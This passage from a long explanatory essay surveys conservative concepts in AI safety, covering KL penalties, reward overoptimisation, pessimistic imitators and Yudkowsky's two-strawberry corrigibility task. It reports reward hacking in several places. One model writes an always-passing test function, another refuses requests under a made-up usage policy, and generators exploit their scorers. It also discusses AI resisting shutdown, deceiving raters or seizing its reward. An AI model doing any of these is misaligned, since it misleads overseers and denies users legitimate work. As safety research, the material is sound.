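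A more capable network can thus be worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Chen and colleagues explain that a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes it knows. High confidence therefore means that one known class fits much better than the others, even if none fits well. A classifier that knows only screwdrivers and hammers could be almost certain that a chisel is a screwdriver.

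Their alternative is close to a conservative concept. Its checks include whether an object is near enough to the training examples of its supposed class and whether another class fits nearly as well. Only the weakest result counts, so an object can't make up for failing one check by doing well on another. The method separately measures how far the object departs from the overall pattern of the training data. It accepted only 7.1% of the unknown aircraft that the classifier was sure about, but it also rejected 69.8% of the known ones.

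That would make it useless for identifying aircraft at an airport. It might be acceptable in a system that makes screwdrivers, because the system can discard seven good designs out of ten and generate more. But the 7.1% applies only to aircraft that nobody had designed to pass the checks. If the system searched for designs that passed, it might find the exceptions, as it might with any other scorer.

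Trainers can also teach a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar things by giving it examples of them. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2024), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, proved that this works if the examples include things similar to the unfamiliar ones it meets later. That is hard to ensure for an AI that invents its own objects, since learning to be unsure about hammers and spoons may not make a classifier unsure about a strange screwdriver.

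Vision-language models learn from a great many captioned pictures, but they still often fail to recognise unusual concepts. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 models that rate how well a picture matches a phrase, using 560 unusual concepts. They set each model's threshold so that only about one ordinary picture in twenty would match any of the phrases. No model reached 80% recognition on the full set or 60% on a harder subset. The average on that subset rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 52.4% for those from 2025, with a drop in 2023.

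Some of these failures may come from errors in the benchmark. Many of its pictures came from web searches, and the harder subset contains those that an older model rated a poor match for their phrase, so it probably includes some wrong search results. Failing to recognise something is also the safer mistake for a conservative system, because the system then declines. Models that answer questions about pictures have trouble with unusual ones too. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 86.7% on ordinary pictures and 58.9% on the hardest unusual ones.

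### Is there one right boundary?

Taylor and colleagues doubt that conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a category with its own unity rather than a collection of things that people happen to find suitably cautious. The open-set experiments by Chen and colleagues give this doubt some support. When their system relied only on the distance from the overall pattern, it accepted 7.0% of the unknown aircraft that the classifier was sure about, but 33.8% of the unknown birds that it was sure about. With a fixed combination of that distance and the class-by-class checks, it accepted 18.9% of these aircraft and 18.6% of these birds. Chen and colleagues had to weight the two kinds of evidence differently for each set of pictures, so no single measure of closeness worked best for all of them.

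Armstrong gives a reason to expect this in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper-left curve of either zero would separate the pictures just as well, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong argues that further pictures, even without labels, show which features matter. If some have a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but if some digits have mismatched left and right halves, other distinctions matter.

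The right boundary around 10,000 screwdrivers depends on which features can vary separately. If every example has a plastic handle, a conservative learner loses little by excluding wooden handles. But the examples also share countless other features, and a learner that required all of them could make almost nothing. To decide which ones to relax, it needs information about tools in general. A modern network may have learned this from other data, which would make the 2016 problem less severe than for a learner that had seen only 20,000 scans.

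### Generators already make ordinary things

Image generators have a lot of this background knowledge. They have learned roughly what captioned pictures look like, so a generator asked for a screwdriver normally produces a typical picture of one rather than searching for the picture a classifier would score highest.

If anything, the results are too typical. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* that these models often lack diversity. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), GPT Image 2 produced ten pictures for each of 50 captions. The average Vendi score, which measures the variety in each set of ten, was about 2.4. A set would score 1 if all its pictures were the same and 10 if they had nothing in common.

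*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on 30 everyday kinds of object. One model drew refrigerators in few colours unless the prompt asked for others. Larger models followed such requests better, but their pictures varied less without them. For a model with known training data, the variety of its pictures had a correlation of 0.85 with the variety of the training pictures. What counts as ordinary for a generator therefore depends on what people photographed.

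Someone who wants an average screwdriver can already get a picture of one without any special theory of conservatism. Getting an actual screwdriver is more difficult. A picture doesn't show whether the steel is hard enough to turn a screw, and without something to show the scale, a tiny screwdriver looks the same as a normal one.

### When a score takes over

Developers often train an image generator further to raise its score on some measure of quality. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, using scores for human preference, for the presence of the right objects and for how well a picture matched its prompt. With each score, the generator produced distorted pictures, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a person's body merged with a bear's head.

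They then tested the scores on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one unflawed picture and one flawed one. The human-preference score was higher for the unflawed picture in 108 pairs and for the flawed one in 94, little better than chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. A new scorer, which they built from about 200 examples to detect such flaws, rated the unflawed picture higher in 161.

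The extra training improved the pictures overall, but it gave the generator no reason to avoid flaws that the preference score missed. Hong and colleagues report that the generator's realism rating on a separate benchmark rose from 0.355 to 0.452 after training on the preference score, and to 0.576 when they added the new scorer. *GARDO* (2025) describes a worse result with a narrower goal, in which a generator rewarded for legible text produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds. Training a language model against a learned reward has the same problem.

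Protein design comes closer to the screwdriver case because the products are physical. Wicky and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used AlphaFold, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. They started with random sequences and kept altering them to raise AlphaFold's confidence that they would fold into a well-defined shape. They selected 150 of the results and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none produced much soluble protein, and none of the few that were even marginally soluble passed both structural tests. The researchers suspected they had made the protein equivalent of adversarial images.

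Their remedy was to keep the shapes but discard the sequences. For each shape, they generated 24 to 48 new sequences with ProteinMPNN, a network trained on known proteins, and used AlphaFold only to check them. The original search had run AlphaFold hundreds of times per design, so the new procedure had far fewer chances to exploit AlphaFold's errors. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas et al., 2022) reports rescuing other failed designs with the same approach. The paper on *AlphaDesign* (2025), a later system, still describes redesign by a generative model as "a crucial ingredient". The method resembles a quantilizer, since it draws candidates from a distribution of fairly normal sequences and then selects among them only lightly.

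The usual AlphaFold check is itself biased. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design* (2026) applied it to 500 natural proteins and to new sequences for the same shapes. At the most thorough setting, 50% of the best ProteinMPNN sequences passed, but very few of the natural ones did. Since even sequences that work in nature can fail, passing is not a good measure of how natural a sequence is.

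Engineers can also put the boundary into the search. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, 2025) describes "objective hacking", in which a search exploits a model's errors in regions where it has no data. To prevent this, *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far each proposed wing is from the 20 most similar wings in the training data, and stops the optimiser from choosing a wing beyond a fixed distance. This conservative boundary is feasible because relatively few numbers describe a wing's shape. For a scan with millions of points, engineers would first have to decide which differences matter.

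The 2016 worry about maximising a classifier's confidence has held up well, including for classifiers trained to resist attacks. The doubt about generators has not held up, at least for pictures, because generators produce typical objects without matching every detail of their examples. The experiments also provide more evidence about strange products than about dangerous ones. The researchers discovered that the failed proteins were duds as soon as they tried to make them, and anyone would notice a screwdriver too small to hold, but a burrito containing a slow poison could pass every test its makers thought to run.

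## The language model: keeping trained behaviour close to known behaviour

Developers start with a language model that has learned to imitate human writing. It writes answers to many questions, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the language model can learn to write answers that score well without pleasing users. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, called the reference model. This model takes the place of Taylor's natural distribution, and the penalty discourages behaviour that would be unusual for the reference model.

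According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually apply this penalty to reasoning models too. However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions recent work that drops it as unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning.

### The price of drift

Training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

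The expected reward is the average score of π's answers, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of drift. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(*y*) × ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*))

For each answer *y*, we divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm, then average the results over the answers that π gives. The average is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

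The exact solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β), where *R*(*y*) is its score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a starting belief, the reference model, using the score as evidence. Because the formula exponentiates the score, an answer that the reward model overrates by 20 points becomes about 485 million times too likely relative to correctly scored answers when β is 1.

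As with the occasional nanomachine burrito, training can make an answer far more likely than it was under the reference model while adding little to the KL divergence, if the answer stays rare. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives some very unusual answers enormous scores. The reference model produces such an answer, scoring *t*, with probability 1/*t*³, and training raises this probability to 10/*t*.

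| Score of the freak answer | Probability before training | Probability after training | Expected reward it adds | KL divergence (nats) | Bits of unnaturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.15 | 23 |
| 10^6 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0003 | 43 |
| 10^9 | 1 in 10^27 | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.0000004 | 63 |

With β at 1, the first freak answer adds 10 points of reward for a penalty of 0.15, and the more extreme ones carry an even smaller penalty. A limit of 10 bits on Taylor's measure would rule out all three changes. It would hold the probability of the first answer to about one in a million, so that the answer adds only 0.001 points.

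Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen whenever the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential. For any target reward, however high, and any limit on divergence, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit, and its answers may be no better than the reference model's. This is no longer possible if the probability of a score *t* instead falls as e^−*t*, because adding 10 points then requires close to 10 nats of divergence, however extreme the answer is. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty improves the answers without limit.

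They then tested some real reward models. The scores one of them gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. A search for texts it overrated found one scoring 2.24, compared with a base of 0.33. But the text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would move the chat model 13.35 nats from its original behaviour and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible texts, so it couldn't rule out worse ones. Designers can remove the danger by capping the reward, but a cap can misstate the goal. For example, a trading program with a capped reward may be scored the same for a very large loss as for an even larger one.

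### More reward, worse answers

Models also go wrong without any freak scores, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and later fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

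Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed one of two curves:

best-of-N sampling: *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because the divergence is *d*², the whole gain is lost when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain is lost at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

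Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. The KL penalty, however, had much the same effect as stopping the training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

If reward models have light tails, the gold score must have fallen for some other reason, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are related to quality. In one of their examples, the reward model errs only on answers of roughly average quality, but its errors there vary more than quality does. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent answer, so searching hard for high scores yields mediocre answers.

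Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the second curve to methods that train a model directly on people's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and relates the useful amount of drift to the amount of data. With *M* comparisons and a divergence limit of *K*, performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln *M* and *K*. Past a certain point, raising *K* does not improve performance unless *M* also increases, and each tenfold increase in *M* raises that point by only a fixed amount.

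A better judge can make the problem harder to see. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large language model as the gold judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When models were trained with judges that gave a score immediately, the gold judge's scores showed the familiar rise and fall. The gold judge gave very high scores to models trained with judges that reasoned first, but those models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. The bogus refusal is an edge case of a good answer that even the gold judge accepted. It also fooled the judge in a public benchmark, where a small model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty because they had not found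 that it improved performance.

A strong penalty can stop such behaviour by stopping the model from learning. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model could cheat by writing its own test function that always reported success. Without a penalty, it submitted a wrong solution along with such a function 49.8% of the time when given the instructions used in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training.

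Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why no setting of the penalty is sure to avoid this trade-off. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose it accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones. If the correct ones were instead wrong and the wrong ones correct, the checker would still accept the same answers and the training record would look the same. A penalty calculated from that record would therefore push the model in the same direction in both cases, and that direction would be wrong in one of them. If a model already prefers correct answers more strongly than the reference model does, pulling it back towards the reference model produces more errors.

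*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a newer alternative to the KL penalty. It steers training towards models whose reward changes little when their parameters change, because reward models tend to be more accurate in those cases. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, but by the same argument it has no general guarantee without further information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues get that information by auditing some of the accepted answers. In their language-model experiment, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

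### Small changes that lead far away

An agent that acts many times can reach an unusual state even though each action looks normal. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a program controls a patient's insulin and is trained with a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. It learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference program each time, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

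Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise drift in the situations an agent reaches as well as in its actions. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the probability ratios themselves, rather than their logarithms, and subtracts 1. This makes a rare but huge ratio count for much more. The first freak answer in the table has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

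Their guarantee requires the proxy reward to have some positive correlation *r* with the true reward under the reference behaviour. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations, they proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward might fall.

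In the glucose simulation, the reference program had a true score of −72,600, and training without a penalty reduced it to −599,000. A KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, no better than the reference program. A χ² penalty on situations and actions gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, penalising situations is the same as penalising actions, and the gain from the χ² penalty was much smaller. The chatbot scored 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no penalty.

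These figures use whichever penalty strength gave the best true score, which designers can't identify without knowing the true reward. But the χ² penalty also did well over a wider range of strengths. A successor, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), uses a max–min rule, which picks the behaviour whose worst case is best.

### A reference model has to guess

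All these penalties assume that the reference behaviour is safe. When the reference is a language model, developers trust the people who wrote its training examples, but the model has only learned to predict what those people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difference can stop the penalties from keeping behaviour safe.

Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the reference model takes it one time in a thousand. The reference model's training minimises KL(person‖reference), which is only 0.001 nats in this case. A new model that copies the reference model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the new model sometimes does something the person never would.

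A careful imitator has to assign some probability to such actions, especially in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove this for Solomonoff induction. For any program that predicts people well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. If this change takes 50 extra bits of code, the second program starts with 2^−50 of the first one's weight. Data from before the event can't alter that ratio, because both programs predict it identically.

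Once the event happens, an agent can therefore switch to pursuing reward for a total penalty of at most 50 bits. Over a million later actions, that averages at most 0.00005 bits per action. The penalty depends on how much code it takes to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward the agent aims for, not on how long the agent keeps going or how safely the people behaved. More examples do use up the simple new events, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

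Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and a model trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It used most of this allowance early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. After a few silences, Mixtral also assigns a high probability to more silence, so continuing the pattern adds almost nothing to the divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the trained teacher's 84.7% of the time with the 10-nat limit and 88.7% of the time with the 20-nat limit.

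A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student said "I didn't want to bother you", so the trained model had probably drifted further from people than from Mixtral. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is not a catastrophe and Mixtral is far from ideal induction. It does show why developers should count total drift rather than drift per word. Silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the same total budget allows less drift per word there.

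The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator assigns it 0%. This resembles consensus sampling, which rejects answers that only one model would give. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks for help. As long as the set includes the correct model of the person, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take any given action. A limit on drift from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on drift from the person. Nobody has a practical version for language models yet.

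### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had earlier applied this kind of pessimism to an agent's beliefs about the world. The agent ranks its world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to actions, and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

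Suppose an agent has four world-models with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A familiar plan earns 0.5 under all of them. A new plan earns 0.9 under the first two and nothing under the others. The new plan has the higher average, 0.81, so an ordinary agent would choose it. A 95% pessimistic agent has to consider the first three models, and the new plan earns nothing under the third, so it chooses the familiar plan. An 85% pessimistic agent would consider only the first two and choose the new plan.

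An agent like this would rarely try anything, so a mentor can act in its place. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to the probability it assigns them. If the mentor would beat the agent's worst case by more than a random margin under these models, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if every plan might earn no reward.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true way of acting are both among the hypotheses the agent considers, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. With probability 1, the agent then eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. The results give no bound on how long this takes. No bound on the agent's total losses is possible in fully general worlds, because some mistakes can't be undone.

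The main safety result is that, for any event *E* simple enough to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This covers disasters that the designers can't describe or wouldn't recognise at the time. The proof uses a copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence from before *E* can favour the true model over the copy. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the copy, any plan that immediately causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The same kind of untestable hypothesis let a reward-seeker past the ordinary imitator, but here it keeps the agent from causing *E*.

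How much pessimism is enough? If *p* is the share of belief that the agent covers, the chance that it is ever the first to cause *E* is at most

(1 − *p*)/(*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the starting probability of the true world-model and *c* is the gloomy copy's probability as a fraction of that. If *w* is one in a thousand and *c* one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − *p* to be at most 10^−11. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent learns about the true world and *w* rises. But even if *w* reached nearly 1, the agent would still have to cover about 99.999999% of its belief. Nobody can carry out the calculation for a rich set of world-models.

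The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter expect a similar advantage over people, who often fail to exploit patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, but their argument is informal. Another informal argument concerns an agent that could seize control of its own reward. If reward comes from the number someone types in one plausible model and from the operators' satisfaction in another, a pessimistic agent won't take over the keyboard to test which model is right.

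### When nobody has done it before

Some jobs, such as designing a new kind of drug, require behaviour that no example contains. A KL penalty allows such behaviour if the reward is high enough. If the reference model gives the right design with a probability of 10^−30, a model that always produces it has a KL divergence of 69 nats from the reference model, and training will favour that design if the extra reward exceeds 69 × β. But an equally improbable design that merely exploits an error in the reward receives the same penalty. The χ² divergence would be about 10^30 in either case, so penalising it instead would in effect rule out both designs.

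Developers can also update the reference model during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces it with the current model, so that training can keep making progress in small steps. The total drift from the original model then has no fixed limit. If an action can become ten times as likely between replacements, ten rounds can make it ten billion times as likely.

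The pessimistic methods leave the first attempt to a person. The imitator asks for help when a plausible model of the person rules out the action, and Cohen and Hutter's agent does not cause a new kind of event until its mentor has done so. After that, the safety result no longer applies to that kind of event, including any harmful side effects that have become familiar.

Every action is new in some respect, if only in its date. The pessimistic agent can still act because it ignores very improbable models, and a model in which an event leads to a bad outcome is very improbable if the event takes a long description. At any given level of pessimism, the agent therefore avoids simple kinds of novelty and allows complicated ones. This is close to requiring a relatively simple boundary around the examples, and it has a similar weakness, since it protects least against harms that are hard to describe.

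If no person can do the job, the mentor can't provide a precedent. The agent may still succeed by combining familiar steps, as long as the result is not a simple new kind of event. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own proposal. They expect it to give "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but not the best possible performance.

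## Two identical strawberries: what the task is meant to test

Nobody has ever made two strawberries that match cell for cell, so an AI given this task would have no example to copy and no mentor to show it how. But the product is only two pieces of fruit. Yudkowsky uses this combination to ask whether people could get a very capable AI to do one modest thing, without having to settle what such an AI ought to do for the world.

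### From one strawberry to two

An earlier version of the task needed only one strawberry and no new technology. By September 2016, Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, had imagined telling an AI to put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam, which a person could do by buying one at a supermarket. The hard part was teaching the AI what a strawberry is from examples that people chose and showed to it, without the AI learning something about the people or the camera instead.

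The two-strawberry version dates from February 2018 at the latest. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky gives the task as "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." He says he "sometimes" puts the problem this way, so he had probably used it before. Harris, the host, had just asked whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could help. Yudkowsky answered that people who search for a clever English sentence that implies doing the nice thing are working on the wrong part of the problem. A request for strawberries raises no deep moral question, but he thought that getting an AI to carry it out without destroying the universe was already "90% of the work, if not 99%".

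Two of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI worded the task more fully in 2022. Rob Bensinger, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, specified that the strawberries go on "this particular plate here". Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, described an AI that has to place them on a plate "and then do nothing else". Soares credited the problem to Yudkowsky, who he said had been pointing at it "for quite some time".

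Requiring the AI to do nothing else makes the task stricter. An AI that made the strawberries and then cured malaria would satisfy the 2018 wording, because the universe would still exist, but it would fail the fuller wording.

### Capable, directed and able to stop

Soares explains what each part of the task tests. Copying a strawberry's cells requires a capable AI. If the AI makes strawberries and not something else, its designers have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it accepts limits, which Soares calls being "corrigible".

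The task has to require advanced capabilities because a weak AI could pass an easier test simply by being unable to cause harm. A robot that can only fetch fruit from a shop, for example, can't build a fortress around the plate. Yudkowsky wanted a task that required sophisticated new biotechnology but was still clearly possible under the laws of physics. An AI that could invent this technology could presumably invent dangerous things too, so if it didn't, that would be evidence of restraint rather than inability.

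Yudkowsky doubts that designers could direct such an AI just by training it to do what they ask. He compares training a neural network to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more copies of their genes and eventually produced a general intelligence. But people don't explicitly aim to spread their genes. They have hundreds of smaller goals, such as good food and friendship, that used to correlate with doing so. He expects that a network trained hard enough on making strawberries would likewise end up with goals that correlated with making them during training but lead to other outcomes afterwards.

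Getting the AI to stop is difficult for the same reason the cauldron robot kept adding machines. Guards, walls or a second superintelligence might make the AI slightly more certain that the strawberries are on the plate. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off too early, since there may then be no strawberries. Yudkowsky says these measures are only a small part of a larger problem, which is getting an advanced AI to do any particular thing.

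Soares allows that an AI might also stop because it is extremely well aligned with people's "delicate" intuitive notion of inaction. During the test, it would behave identically to an AI that accepts limits, but the two could differ afterwards. If the users changed their minds about what the AI may do, the one that accepts limits should accept the new limit, while the one that had only learned their old idea of inaction might not.

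Part of the task's appeal is that an AI can do it correctly without taking over the world. Someone looking for real examples of AI overreach contrasted it with the strategy game *Civilization IV*, where taking over the world is one of the intended ways to win, so a program that does it hasn't gone wrong. An AI that took over the world to do more research on copying strawberries would plainly have gone wrong.

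### Diamond, strawberries and what humanity would want

Soares thinks it would be a simpler engineering problem to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, though that goal is far more destructive. Designers would still have to direct the AI at a concept of their choosing, but they wouldn't have to make it stop or accept correction. Diamond is also a simpler concept. It is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, whereas a strawberry is a complicated living thing, and "identical at the cellular level" requires a complicated comparison.

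Carrying out humanity's considered wishes is a much harder goal than making the strawberries. Yudkowsky calls these wishes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

| Goal | What designers must convey | Must the AI stop? | If it fully succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much diamond as possible | A simple arrangement of atoms | No | Everyone becomes diamond |
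| Two identical strawberries | "Strawberry", "identical" and "nothing else" | Yes | Two strawberries, and otherwise the same world |
| Humanity's considered wishes | How to work out what people would want | No | A future that people would endorse on reflection |

Bensinger uses "strawberry alignment" to mean the ability to use an AI safely for a task like making the strawberries. He considers it vastly easier than "CEV alignment", because the designers have to convey far fewer human values and the AI needs fewer abilities. He admits that the result would be more brittle, because its safety would depend on people choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures.

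This ranking matters to MIRI's strategy. Bensinger and his colleagues expected a dangerous period in which more and more groups could build an AI capable of destroying the world. They hoped that the first careful group would use a limited AI for one job that ended this period, and that humanity could then take its time over CEV. Yudkowsky gave the example of melting every computing cluster with more than four GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, but added that he wouldn't choose this. As in the strawberry task, the AI would have to invent something powerful, use it for one purpose and stop. Soares also recommends giving the first AGIs simple, limited goals that would end the danger.

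Mitchell Porter, another commenter, thought this amounted to designing an AI that could take over the world and deciding later how to use it. He preferred to work out how to implement CEV before anyone built AGI, so that whoever built it first would know what to do. Bensinger answered that an AI that went straight to CEV would take just as much control of the future, and that people would have had less time to decide what direction it should take. He predicted that getting CEV right would take decades of experience with working AGI. Even if he is right, part of Porter's worry remains, because an AI that accepts the limits its users set will also carry out their bad decisions.

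### Might it be easier to point to a person's goals?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the strawberry task was easier than CEV. She expected "the utility function of a given agent", which scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it, to be a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical definition. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" has no such definition, because "undesirable" covers so much. If she is right, designers could describe what it means for an agent to want something, tell the AI whose wants to serve, and let it work out the details.

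John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, didn't think anyone could realistically define a limited impact without a great deal of information about which changes people care about. For instance, growing a strawberry uses up sugar and warms the air. An AI has to know that people don't mind this but would mind if it used up the neighbours' water supply.

Yudkowsky agreed that Kosoy's method would be easier for creatures with a known utility function. If people were paperclip maximisers and knew what a paperclip was, they could build another paperclip maximiser. But people don't have a known utility function, so designers would have to infer what people want in situations nobody has faced, using only data from when the AI was too weak to be dangerous. They would also have no reliable measurement to check their answer, since a powerful AI can deceive or disassemble the human raters. He considered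 this much harder than training an AI to accept correction.

To address tampering, Kosoy proposed an AI that would identify programs already running in the physical world before anyone switched it on, in a sense of "program" broad enough to include a human mind. It would then work out which of them were agents and what they wanted. Taking a person apart afterwards wouldn't change what the AI concluded about their wants, because that conclusion depends on the earlier program. The AI would also study the whole program and not just the person's past choices, which should help it predict what the person would want in new situations. Kosoy acknowledged that it isn't trivial to define which programs are running or which ones are agents, but thought her mathematical framework could do so at least to a first approximation.

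The two sides are partly talking about different difficulties. A short definition of "what this agent wants" may exist, as Kosoy expects, but still give poor answers for beings as inconsistent as people. Wentworth pointed out that how much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose an AI compares 100 possible futures. If every estimate is within 5% of the truth, it will choose a future nearly as good as the best one. If it is exactly right about 95 but rates the five worst at ten times the value of the best, it will choose one of those five.

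Bensinger feared that an almost correct version of CEV might have a small chance of creating suffering on an enormous scale, since such an AI deals with minds and what they feel. He thought an almost correct strawberry maker that didn't model its operators at all posed much less of this danger. Kosoy agreed that even a tiny risk of this kind was terrifying, though she didn't find the scenarios she could think of very likely. So the strawberry task might be the better one to attempt first even if it is harder to define than CEV.

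### A kind AI would fail

One objection in the comments on Soares's post is that even a well-aligned AI would fail the task. More than 150,000 people die every day. An AI that cared about people and had just invented a way to build living tissue cell by cell could probably save many of them, but the task requires it not to try. It would also have to do nothing while other groups moved closer to building a dangerous AI. Designers could therefore succeed in making an AI that cares about people and still fail the test, so the test might be harder than anything humanity needs to do to survive.

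The objection seems right about an AI that acts on its own view of what is good, which Bostrom calls a sovereign. It is weaker against the task-directed AI that Soares has in mind. Such an AI could value a human life far above a strawberry and still leave the next decision to its users, who might then ask it to work on medicine. The objection does establish that failing the test doesn't show that an AI is harmful, since an AI would fail whether it cured malaria instead or turned the Earth into strawberry research stations.

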